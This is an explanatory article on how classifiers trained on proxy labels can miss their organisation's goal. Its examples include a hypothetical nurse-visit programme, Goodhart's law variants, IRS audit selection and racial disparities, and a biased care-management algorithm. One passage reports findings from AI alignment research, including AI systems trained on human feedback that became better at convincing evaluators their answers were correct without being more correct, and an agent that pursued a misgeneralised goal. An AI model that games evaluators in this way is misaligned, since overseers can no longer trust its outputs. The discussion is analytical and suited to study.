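# Proxy objectives and goal mismatch in deployed classifiers

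## What a classifier optimises and how that can differ from the goal

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories using information about each case. Banks use classifiers to pick out loan applicants who may default, tax authorities to choose returns for audit, and hospitals to find patients who may soon fall seriously ill. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the rule until it predicts a recorded outcome well in past cases. The organisation that uses the classifier usually has a different aim, such as healthier patients or the recovery of unpaid tax. The recorded outcome is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that aim. A classifier can predict the proxy very well while the decisions based on its predictions do little for the aim, or even work against it.

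### From examples to decisions

A hypothetical health programme offers regular nurse visits and has 100 places for 1,000 patients. Its managers have records from earlier years that give each patient's features, which are age, diagnoses, prescriptions and past hospital stays. The managers also know which patients had an emergency admission in the following year. This outcome is the label, written 1 for an admission and 0 for none. One patient's features and label together make one training example.

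The model turns a patient's features into a score between 0 and 1. A loss function measures how far the score is from the label, often as the squared difference. A score of 0.8 gives a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for a patient who went into hospital and 0.8² = 0.64 for one who stayed at home. The training program computes the average loss over all the examples, works out which small change to the model's internal numbers would lower it, makes that change, and repeats this many times.

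Suppose 100 patients have identical features, so the model has to give them all the same score, and 30 of them went into hospital. A score of 0.5 gives an average squared loss of 0.25, a score of 0.2 gives 0.22, and a score of 0.3 gives 0.21, the minimum. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the general result that the score with the lowest expected squared loss is the probability of the label given the features. The classifier is therefore optimised to predict this probability. The calculation uses the features, the label and the loss, and the patients' health affects the result only as far as the label reflects it.

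A score is calibrated when predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 are later admitted. Calibration describes the group of people who share a score, not the chance for any one of them, and it can hold for a whole population while failing in some part of it. It is also measured against the label, so a calibrated score can still be a poor guide to the goal if the label is a poor proxy for that goal.

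The organisation needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. With 100 places, the threshold is in effect the score of the hundredth patient in the ranking. Where capacity is not fixed, the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a sick patient does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile whenever 99p exceeds 1 − p, where p is the probability of illness, so the right threshold is 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of mistakes, which is the right aim only when both kinds do equal harm.

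### The chain from goal to outcome

Several translations lie between what the managers want and what happens to the patients:

decision goal → target construct → label → loss → learned rule → threshold → decision → outcome

The decision goal is what the organisation wants its decisions to achieve, here better health among the 1,000 patients. The target construct is the property the decisions should depend on, and often nobody can observe it directly. The managers might choose severity of illness. Some of the most severely ill patients are too ill for a nurse's visit to help, while some with milder illness would stay out of hospital if someone checked their medication. Selecting patients by severity would then give places to the wrong people, even if severity were measured perfectly.

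The label a classifier is trained on can also differ from the construct it is meant to represent. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers often train these models on re-arrests, but police arrest some racial groups more than others even for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates. A model can therefore predict re-arrest accurately but still be quite inaccurate about who reoffends. The developers of a widely used American care-management algorithm similarly used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it.

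Accurate records do not close this gap. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, discusses a 1990s pneumonia project in which the deaths were, as far as anyone knows, counted correctly. A rule learned from those records rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because doctors had given them more intensive care. The doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care, but the records did not contain that information.

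Even with a good label, a classifier can fail its goal because of its loss function. *Classification* mentions a classifier that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. Because such accidents are rare, this classifier scores very well if the loss only counts errors, but it is useless for identifying who is at risk.

A classifier learns its rule from a sample, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the average loss on that sample as itself a proxy for the average loss over the population. Suppose that nearly all the very sick patients in the programme's old records attended one clinic. A rule that relied on the clinic's code would have a low training loss but would fail once the clinic began to take ordinary patients.

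The remaining links depend more on the organisation than on the model. If the managers leave the threshold at the software's default of 0.5, patients with a 40% chance of an emergency are not offered a place. If they set it at 0.2 and 250 patients exceed it, staff may give the 100 places to whoever answers the phone first, regardless of how the model ranked them. And if the nurses visit only during working hours, patients with jobs will miss the visits and won't benefit even if they were correctly selected.

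Acting on predictions can also change the outcomes recorded in the data. The standard mathematics of classification assumes that it doesn't, but *Classification* points out that this assumption often fails. For example, a school that learns that a student may drop out gives extra help, and the student stays. In the health programme, successful visits would keep high-scoring patients out of hospital, which would make the classifier's predictions for those patients look wrong.

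The accuracy figure usually reported for a classifier reflects what Tal calls the "label-matching" conception of accuracy, in which a model is fully accurate when its outputs match every label. The figure doesn't measure the steps in this chain that come before the label or after the threshold.

### A wrong objective and a wrong rule

A wrong objective and a wrongly learned rule need different remedies. The objective is wrong when the label or the loss does not express what people want. A model that fits it perfectly will still disappoint, and more data of the same sort only makes the model better at the wrong task. In other cases the objective is right, but training produces a rule that agrees with it on the training examples and departs from it elsewhere. More varied examples can help with this second problem. Managers can tell the two apart by checking the labels in cases that ended badly.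 If the model predicted the label correctly and the decision was still poor, the fault lies in the objective or in something after the threshold. If the label is sound and the prediction disagrees with it, the rule may be at fault, although even the best rule will miss some individual cases.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the second gap in terms that also apply to classifiers. Two different parameter settings can both do well on the training data but give different answers on new data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random initial parameter values.

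A classifier can also learn a worse rule even when its loss accurately reflects how bad the organisation considers each kind of error. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In one version they wrote the 99-to-1 weighting into the loss. In the other they trained with an ordinary loss and adjusted the predictions afterwards. The second version did better on the weighted loss at every stage of training and in every run. The researchers attribute this to heavy weighting, which pushes all the predictions towards pneumonia and leaves little to gain from telling the doubtful cases apart. The result comes from two applications, so it may not hold everywhere.

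Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, calls the two gaps goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). As an example of the first, the report cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. For the second, it cites a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates misspecification with a failure of "outer" alignment, and notes that both gaps can occur in one system.

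The term "inner" misalignment fits classifiers less well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used it to describe a model that itself searches among possible outputs or plans for those that rank high on some internal objective, when that objective differs from the training loss. They compare ordinary learned rules to a bottle cap, which a designer optimised to keep water in but which optimises nothing itself. They say image classifiers are generally like the bottle cap in this respect.

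Shah and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that a system competently serve an aim other than the intended one when it was capable of serving the intended one. The system need not have an internal goal, so the definition can apply to a classifier. The rule based on the clinic code would consistently steer places towards one clinic rather than make random errors, which can be worse than a breakdown that everybody notices. Unlike an agent, a classifier of this kind only produces a score for each case. It does not plan over several steps or act to keep its scores high. Any harm comes from the decisions that people or other software base on its scores.

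### Goodhart's law

A proxy that tracks the goal well in old records may track it badly once an organisation uses it to make selections. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

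In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, and concede in a footnote that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for high noise. In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage, even if it worked well in a breeze. These two variants require only selection, so they can affect the health programme on its first day.

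Causal and adversarial effects occur only when someone acts. In the causal variant, the action changes the measure without achieving the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by hand without adding any learning. The programme's managers would make the same mistake if they discouraged patients from using the emergency department and took the lower count for better health. In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure to serve their own aims. Once clinics know that certain diagnoses win a place, some will record those diagnoses more freely.

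In a simple model of the regressional variant, G is a patient's true need, in standard deviations from the average, and the proxy is P = G + E, where the error E is independent of G. Both G and E are assumed to be normally distributed with the same variance. If the managers could see G and gave the 100 places to the neediest tenth of patients, the average need among those patients would be 1.755, the mean of the top 10% of a standard normal distribution.

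Patients are selected using only the proxy, P. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the correlation between proxy and goal as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. With equal variances, the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.707. The average need among the selected patients is therefore 0.707 × 1.755 = 1.24. Their average proxy score is 2.48, half of which is error. Under these assumptions, only about 47 of the 100 neediest patients get a place.

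*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it, while Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both are partly right, because Bayes' rule corrects the managers' estimate of need but doesn't change which patients they choose. It tells them to halve every score, so they will expect an average need of 1.24 instead of 2.48, but the ranking stays the same and the same 100 patients get the places. Choosing patients better requires better information. For example, averaging two proxies whose errors are independent and equally large would raise the average need of the patients chosen from 1.24 to 1.43.

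### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

When errors are normally distributed, stricter selection keeps raising the average value of the goal among the selected cases, even as the correlation between proxy and goal among those cases fades towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

Heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values far more often than normal errors of the same variance, change this. As a simplified example, suppose the programme's scores are exact for 980 patients, but faulty records make the scores of 10 patients 7 standard deviations too high and those of another 10 patients 7 too low, regardless of need. The variance of the error is 0.02 × 49 = 0.98, almost the same as before. The table gives the average need among the patients selected.

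| Places for 1,000 patients | Selection on need itself | Normal error | Rare, very large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.755 | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 1.88 | 0 |

With 100 places, the rare errors do less damage than the normally distributed ones, because they waste only 10 places and the other 90 are filled almost perfectly. With 10 places, every place goes to a faulty record, so the programme does no better than choosing at random. A very high score usually reflects both high need and a sizeable error when errors are normally distributed, but one enormous error is more likely to explain it when they are heavy-tailed. The stricter the selection, the more it favours records with these enormous errors.

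El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal with an upper limit and a proxy whose error follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. They prove that as selection tightens, the average goal value first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to what it would be with no selection. Among the top-scoring cases, the correlation between proxy and goal can turn negative. This is because a case with a low goal value needs a larger error to be selected, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. As a rough guide for such errors, they suggest that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 should not be used to select fewer than the top 14%. By the same formula, a programme that selects the top 10% would need a correlation of about 0.995.

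Even when a measure correlates well with the goal, the option that scores highest on it can be a very bad choice. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a recommender system's designers underestimated how far its suggestions would shift a user's tastes. Across 100,000 possible settings, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, although 56,539 was attainable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a toy model and do not present it as proof that real systems behave this way.

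The effect of selection depends on more than the tails, because errors may depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where the largest errors go with the lowest goal values. Stricter selection then drives the average goal value down to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail of the error is lighter. The health programme would face a similar problem if patients who needed little care but had easy access to doctors built up the longest medical records and so got the highest scores. Before filling the places, the managers could check for this by having a nurse assess the patients at the very top of the list and a few from further down.

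## Stating the goal as a decision with costs and benefits

A nurse reviewing the top of the list can tell whether the right patients are there only if the managers have decided what the places are for. "Better health" is too vague to settle that or to guide the choice of a label. A more useful statement of the goal describes a decision: who makes it, what they do when a score is high, how many cases they can handle, and what each right or wrong decision is worth and to whom. It also lists the effects that this valuation leaves out.

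For the health programme, the statement might read as follows. Once a year, the managers choose which patients get a year of nurse visits, and the rest get ordinary care. There are 100 places, which cost $500 each. An avoided emergency admission is worth $10,000, which covers the hospital's costs and an allowance for the patient's distress. The managers have put no value on the relief that visits bring to family carers, or on the worry of patients they turn down. If they write this down before anyone trains a model, a doctor or a patients' group can object to the $10,000 or to the omissions while changes are still easy to make.

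### High risk and high benefit

In the statement, the benefit comes from admissions that the visits prevent, so the managers need to know which patients the visits would help. These may not be the patients most likely to go into hospital. Suppose 100 of the patients are very frail and another 100 keep forgetting their medication. Without visits, 60 of the frail patients and 30 of the forgetful ones would have an emergency admission. With visits, the numbers would be 55 and 15.

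A perfectly calibrated classifier gives the frail patients a score of 0.6 and the forgetful ones 0.3, so ranking by risk assigns every place to a frail patient. The visits then prevent 5 admissions, worth $50,000, which is what the places cost. If the forgetful patients got the places instead, the visits would prevent 15 admissions, for a net gain of $100,000. Better prediction of admissions would not reveal this, because the label records what happened to each patient under only one kind of care.

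*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor et al., 2023) gives the example of a student likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. Extra support would do less for that student than for one struggling with the work. An action can also raise the risk that prompted it. The paper cites evidence that higher bail can make reoffending more likely, and points out that a higher loan premium can make repayment less likely.

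For some decisions, predicting risk is enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and obviously keeps people dry. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors devised this example and argue that many policy problems are similar. Wang and colleagues disagree, and say they found no real problem in which the best action was clear without studying its effects. The health programme's managers could study the effects of visits by giving some places to eligible patients at random for a year, then comparing admissions with and without visits for each type of patient. A lender running a similar trial might wait years to learn who repaid.

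### What an audit is worth

Risk and benefit are more closely related in tax audits. An audit recovers tax that the taxpayer failed to report, so predicting underreporting roughly predicts how much the audit will recover. Even so, an agency could reasonably rank the same returns in several ways.

Suppose return A has a 95% chance of hiding $500 in unpaid tax, and return B has a 10% chance of hiding $10,000. The expected unpaid tax is $475 for A and $1,000 for B. Audit costs also differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average cost of auditing people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers in the United States. An audit costs $369.70 for claimants with substantial business income and $23.09 for the others. In the table, return B has the higher cost and return A the lower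 one.

| Objective | Return A | Return B | Audit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding unpaid tax | 95% | 10% | A |
| Expected unpaid tax | $475 | $1,000 | B |
| Expected unpaid tax minus audit cost | $452 | $630 | B |
| Expected unpaid tax per dollar of audit cost | $20.57 | $2.70 | A |

The choice between the last two rows depends on what limits the agency. If it can do 100 audits whatever they cost, returns like B bring in $63,030 after costs and returns like A bring in $45,191. If it has $10,000 to spend and plenty of both types, it can audit 433 returns like A and expect to find about $206,000, or audit 27 like B and expect to find $27,000. A statement of capacity therefore has to specify whether the limit is a number of cases, staff hours or money.

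All four rows list payoffs only for the agency. A fuller table has a column for the taxpayer and another for the rest of the public.

| Decision and truth | Tax agency | Taxpayer | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, taxpayer owes more | Recovers tax, pays for the audit | Pays the tax and perhaps a penalty | May report more honestly |
| Audit, return is correct | Pays for the audit | Loses time, may wait for a refund, may stop claiming a credit | Little effect |
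| No audit, taxpayer owes more | Loses the tax | Keeps the money | Cover the shortfall |
| No audit, return is correct | No cost | No cost | No effect |

Leaving one harm out of the calculation can change which return is better to audit. There is a 5% chance that return A was reported correctly and a 90% chance that return B was. If auditing someone who reported correctly does them more than about $210 of harm, return A becomes the better choice, even when the agency can do a fixed number of audits. This harm doesn't appear in the agency's accounts because it falls on the taxpayer. Recovered tax is a gain to the agency, but for the country as a whole it is a transfer from one holder to another. The country benefits from what the government does with the money and from the audit's effect on other people's honesty.

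### How the objective changes who faces an audit

Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits of them. The IRS does not record race, so they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They calculated the racial gap in audit rates by two methods, one likely to understate it and one likely to overstate it. They used North Carolina voter records, in which people report their race, to check that the methods erred in those directions. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although its automated selection does not use race.

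In their main breakdown, 70% to 73% of the gap came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants with similar underreporting, so larger amounts of unpaid tax did not explain the gap. The researchers therefore simulated other ways of choosing returns, using nearly 72,000 random audits that included returns the IRS would normally pass over. They ranked the credit claimants in this sample and selected the top 1.45%, the share of claimants that the IRS actually audited.

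One objective was to find overclaimed refundable credits (credits the government pays even to people who owe no tax). Public documents describe this as the aim of the IRS's main selection program for claimants. The other objective was to find the most underreported tax from any source. The researchers tried each objective with a machine-learned prediction and with the true amounts, as if the agency had perfect foresight. The table shows their lower estimates of the racial gap.

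| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting on selected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | not comparable |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

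Changing the objective reversed the racial gap in audit rates. If the agency kept its original objective, it would audit Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others even with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims. Prediction errors also made the gap larger than the overclaims would justify.

The two objectives select returns with different kinds of mistake. An overclaimed credit can't exceed the credit itself, which was at most $6,143 for the Earned Income Tax Credit in 2014, while underreported business income has no such limit. With perfect foresight, 86% of the returns chosen for total underreporting had underreported business income, against 27% of those chosen for credit overclaims. The people underreporting the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children a person may claim were more common among Black claimants, appearing on about 27%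 of their returns against 16% for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that one cause is a lower marriage rate combined with rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child.

Under the new objective, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% at the same audit rate. The average audit would cost about $345 instead of about $33, by the study's figures. Average underreporting on the selected returns would rise by about $4,200, so the researchers conclude that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. But they measured underreporting with unusually thorough audits, and an ordinary audit might find less.

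Their conclusion also depends on the agency having more to spend. On a fixed budget, the agency could pay for only about 97 of the other audits in place of 1,000 credit-focused ones. At the study's averages, the 1,000 audits would uncover about $5.1 million in overclaimed credits, and the 97 would uncover about $1 million in unpaid tax, or somewhat more if the agency audited only those at the very top of the list. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants in the short term, and suggest that it could cut costs by checking more business expenses by post.

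The earlier *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used the same random audits to compare taxpayers at all income levels. Both the frequency and the size of underreporting rose with income. The researchers first trained classifiers to predict whether a taxpayer had underreported by more than $200. More flexible classifiers were more accurate, but they moved audits further towards people on low and middle incomes. When the researchers instead trained a model to predict the amount underreported, audits shifted strongly towards high earners and brought in more revenue. The toy example of returns A and B involves the same choice on a small scale.

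They then ranked returns by expected yield per dollar of audit cost. Because audits by post are so cheap, nearly all the audits went to people on lower incomes, even though the model still predicted amounts. Whether a model predicts a probability or an amount therefore greatly affects how audits are distributed across incomes. It does not appear to drive the racial gap among credit claimants, for whom Elzayn and colleagues found that the kind of underreporting mattered more.

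### What the IRS counts, and what it has changed

*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists four targets that IRS planners can adjust for audits of refundable credits: the revenue gained, the share of audits that yield nothing, the time per audit and the share of taxpayers who reply. Staff hours and the supply of suspicious returns limit the plan. In recent years planners have mostly chosen to maximise revenue. IRS officials said that different targets tend to produce similar plans when resources stay the same, so a new target may change little unless the agency also changes its staffing.

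The IRS judges its automated selection system mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax return. The agency wants this rate to be low so that it doesn't bother people who reported correctly. But if a taxpayer doesn't answer the audit letters, the IRS withholds the refund and records a change, as it would if it had confirmed an error. Between 25% and 36% of the system's audits ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022.

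Suppose that out of 100 audits, 50 confirm an error, 20 clear the taxpayer and 30 get no reply. The official no-change rate would be 20%, but the rate among taxpayers who replied would be 29%. Planners who rely on the official figure may direct more audits at people who are unlikely to reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, but also that past research did not suggest that many of those who don't reply were entitled to the credit. The IRS agreed to also calculate the rate without audits that got no reply.

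After the first version of the racial-gap study appeared, the IRS (2023) told the Senate's finance committee that it had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and promised to publish the results of two pilot schemes. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reports in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS brought in a new scoring model in 2024, and that the division that handles most audits of credit claimants started 86,521 of them that year, down 53% from 183,607. One pilot uses machine learning to find people who don't qualify for credits. The other looks for claimants with doubtful business expenses, to test whether such audits would raise more money and narrow the racial gap.

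As of May 2025, the IRS had no results from these changes and had set no numerical goal for reducing the gap. Managers said they wanted to choose taxpayers solely by their risk of noncompliance. That aim doesn't specify whether noncompliance means any error, an overclaimed credit or the total tax unpaid, and the choice among these made a large difference in the simulations.

The agency also turned towards richer taxpayers for a time. *IRS Increased Audits of High Income Individuals During FY2024* (Fox Rothschild, 2025) notes that the 2024 plan had nearly 2.5 times as many audits of people with incomes above $400,000 as the average for 2019 to 2023. *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News) reports that audits then collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other employees. By September 2026, audits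 still fell mainly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, according to *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

Meanwhile, the measure behind the old objective got worse. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the share of refundable-credit spending that the government should not have paid rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. These totals don't establish whether the cut in audits caused the increase, but they do show why an official accountable for improper payments might judge the new policy differently from one accountable for total revenue.

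### Whose goal counts

Outside pressure contributed to the IRS's focus on credits. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration protected the credit's funding by agreeing to stricter enforcement. The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), in a letter on the Treasury's website, links later pressure for such audits to official reports on improper payments. An overclaimed credit counts as an improper payment, while a business owner's unpaid income tax generally does not. Congress does not require the IRS to put credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so the agency could choose differently, but it would have to defend a higher figure for improper payments in those reports.

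A private firm can have a clear goal, predict the right outcome and still make decisions that are bad for the public. Suppose a lender earns $300 when a borrower repays and loses $2,000 when one defaults. Lending to an applicant with a 12% chance of default earns the lender an expected $24. If the borrower gains $100 by repaying and loses $1,500 by defaulting, the borrower's expected loss is $92, and the two parties together lose an expected $68. The lender's classifier may be perfectly calibrated, and a more accurate one would still leave the borrower's loss out of the calculation.

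*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this difference with two functions. A social welfare function rates outcomes by what a public planner cares about, including how they are distributed across groups, while a private objective represents what the firm wants. In the paper's example, an employer uses past performance reviews to predict how well applicants will work, but the reviews may be biased against some applicants. The paper argues that a public-minded employer should still train the most accurate model it can and allow for the bias afterwards, for instance by setting a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group.

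They take the recorded outcome as given. The tax researchers could choose between two outcomes, and each put different people at the top of the list, so setting a different threshold for each group could not have replaced that choice. Employers may also face legal limits on using separate thresholds.

For private employers, Rambachan and colleagues recommend disclosure of the data, the training procedure and the decision rule. Without it, a regulator can't easily tell whether a firm uses a characteristic because it predicts good work or because it screens out a group. In their model, full disclosure lets the regulator eliminate discrimination if people with the same observed characteristics are equally productive whatever their group. Disclosure would help less with the lender, because a regulator would find a sound model and a correct calculation of profit, and would still need a rule or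 a charge to make the lender count the borrower's loss.

### Whether to predict individual outcomes at all

Wang and colleagues argue that in many settings the problem is the whole approach of using machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person, which they call "predictive optimisation". They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and closely studied eight with serious consequences, including tools for pre-trial detention, hiring and medical care.

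They make seven objections. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the label may differ from what the organisation cares about. Training data rarely match the people the organisation applies the system to, social outcomes are hard to predict, and errors fall unevenly across groups. People can't easily contest a decision, and some learn to manipulate the inputs. The researchers found full or partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, and that detaining people requires a stronger justification than advertising holidays.

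The argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is stronger than the argument that other methods work better. The eight cases are not a random sample, and many of the entries rest on evidence from similar systems or on the researchers' own analysis. The entries also compare the systems mainly with their developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but a manager who has to fill 100 places needs a comparison with the other ways of filling them.

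Wang and colleagues also describe mismatches in those other ways of making decisions. Human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and people can use it without ever stating a goal. Written rules tend to have vague aims and crude categories, interest groups can get favoured categories added, and officials rarely test whether the rules work. Politicians themselves chose the deal that led to heavy auditing of credit claimants. The researchers reply that officials could test their rules, and that simple formulas people can work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. They also suggest partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance.

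The health programme's figures allow such a comparison. The perfectly calibrated risk classifier gave every place to a frail patient and prevented 5 admissions. A lottery among the 200 patients who were either frail or forgetful would prevent 10 on average. Doctors who always chose the sickest patients would also prevent 5, because they would be pursuing the same mistaken goal as the classifier. Offering visits to people who had missed their prescriptions could prevent up to 15, if the pharmacy's records identified the right patients.

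## Choosing the label the classifier learns to predict

Pharmacy records show which patients didn't collect a prescription. Some forgot, but others couldn't afford it, went to another pharmacy, or stopped the medicine on a doctor's advice. The records don't identify patients who collect their tablets every month but don't take them. A classifier that learns to predict missed prescriptions will find patients who are likely to miss one, and these may not be the patients the health programme's managers want to find.

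Before choosing a label, the managers need to name the target construct, which in their case is how much a year of nurse visits would lower a patient's chance of an emergency admission. Nobody can observe that for one patient, so they list the records that might stand in for it. For each record, they ask how a patient comes to have a high value and which patients could be in the same condition without one.

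| Candidate label | How a patient gets a high value | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed prescriptions | The pharmacy has no record of a collection | People who collect medicine but don't take it |
| Emergency admission | The patient reaches a hospital and a doctor admits them | People who stay at home when seriously ill |
| Total cost of care | The patient sees doctors often or has expensive treatment | Ill people who rarely see a doctor |
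| Number of chronic conditions | Doctors diagnose and record several illnesses | People with undiagnosed illnesses |
| Nurse's assessment | A nurse examines the patient and expects visits to help | People whose problems the nurse overlooks |

The nurse's assessment comes closest to the target construct but takes the most work. The managers could pay for it on a random sample of patients and check which of the cheaper labels agrees with it best. If none agrees well enough, they can combine several labels or collect the nurse's assessment for every patient. Skipping these steps risks label choice bias, a systematic error that occurs because the label differs from the target construct. The best-documented case of this bias comes from programmes much like this one.

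### The care-management algorithm

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) attributes the tool to the company Optum. The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for consideration. For others in the top 45%, the hospital asked the patient's doctor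 to consider enrolment.

Ideally, the score would have estimated how much each patient stood to gain. Health systems avoided this causal question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most. The developers used cost as a proxy for need. Their model used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year.

Cost was a reasonable label in several ways. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurers record spending carefully, and sicker people cost more on average. Predicting cost was also common in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

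The score predicted cost well for both groups, so anyone who compared the predictions with the label would have found little wrong. At the median score, a year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The researchers instead compared the scores with illness. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Like cost, a count of diagnoses depends on seeing a doctor, so the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

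The gap arose because Black patients with a given number of conditions cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to getting care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. A model that predicts cost accurately has to reproduce this difference.

To see how much the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. The 46.5% figure therefore measures the disparity and is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

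### Equal need, unequal spending

Perfect predictions of cost can produce this result. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with need spread evenly from 0 to 20 in both. Care for a patient in group A costs one unit per unit of need, while a patient in group B receives only 70% of that spending at the same need. A programme predicts every patient's cost correctly and enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least 10.

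Patients in group A qualify when their need reaches 10. In group B, cost is 0.7 times need, so patients qualify when their need reaches 10 ÷ 0.7 = 14.3. The programme therefore accepts a group A patient with a need of 10 but turns away a group B patient with a need of 14. The table compares this selection with giving the same 786 places to the patients with the greatest need.

| Ranking | Enrolled from A | Enrolled from B | Average need of those enrolled |
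|---|---|---|---|
| By cost | 500 | 286 | 15.8 |
| By need | 393 | 393 | 16.1 |

Across all 2,000 patients, cost and need have a correlation of 0.94, and ranking by cost achieves 98% of the best possible average need. Cost is an excellent proxy by these overall measures, but ranking by it causes 107 patients in group B to lose their places to healthier people in group A. The overall measures barely reflect these errors because most patients are far from the cut-off and end up on the correct side of it. The errors are concentrated near the cut-off, where they always favour group A.

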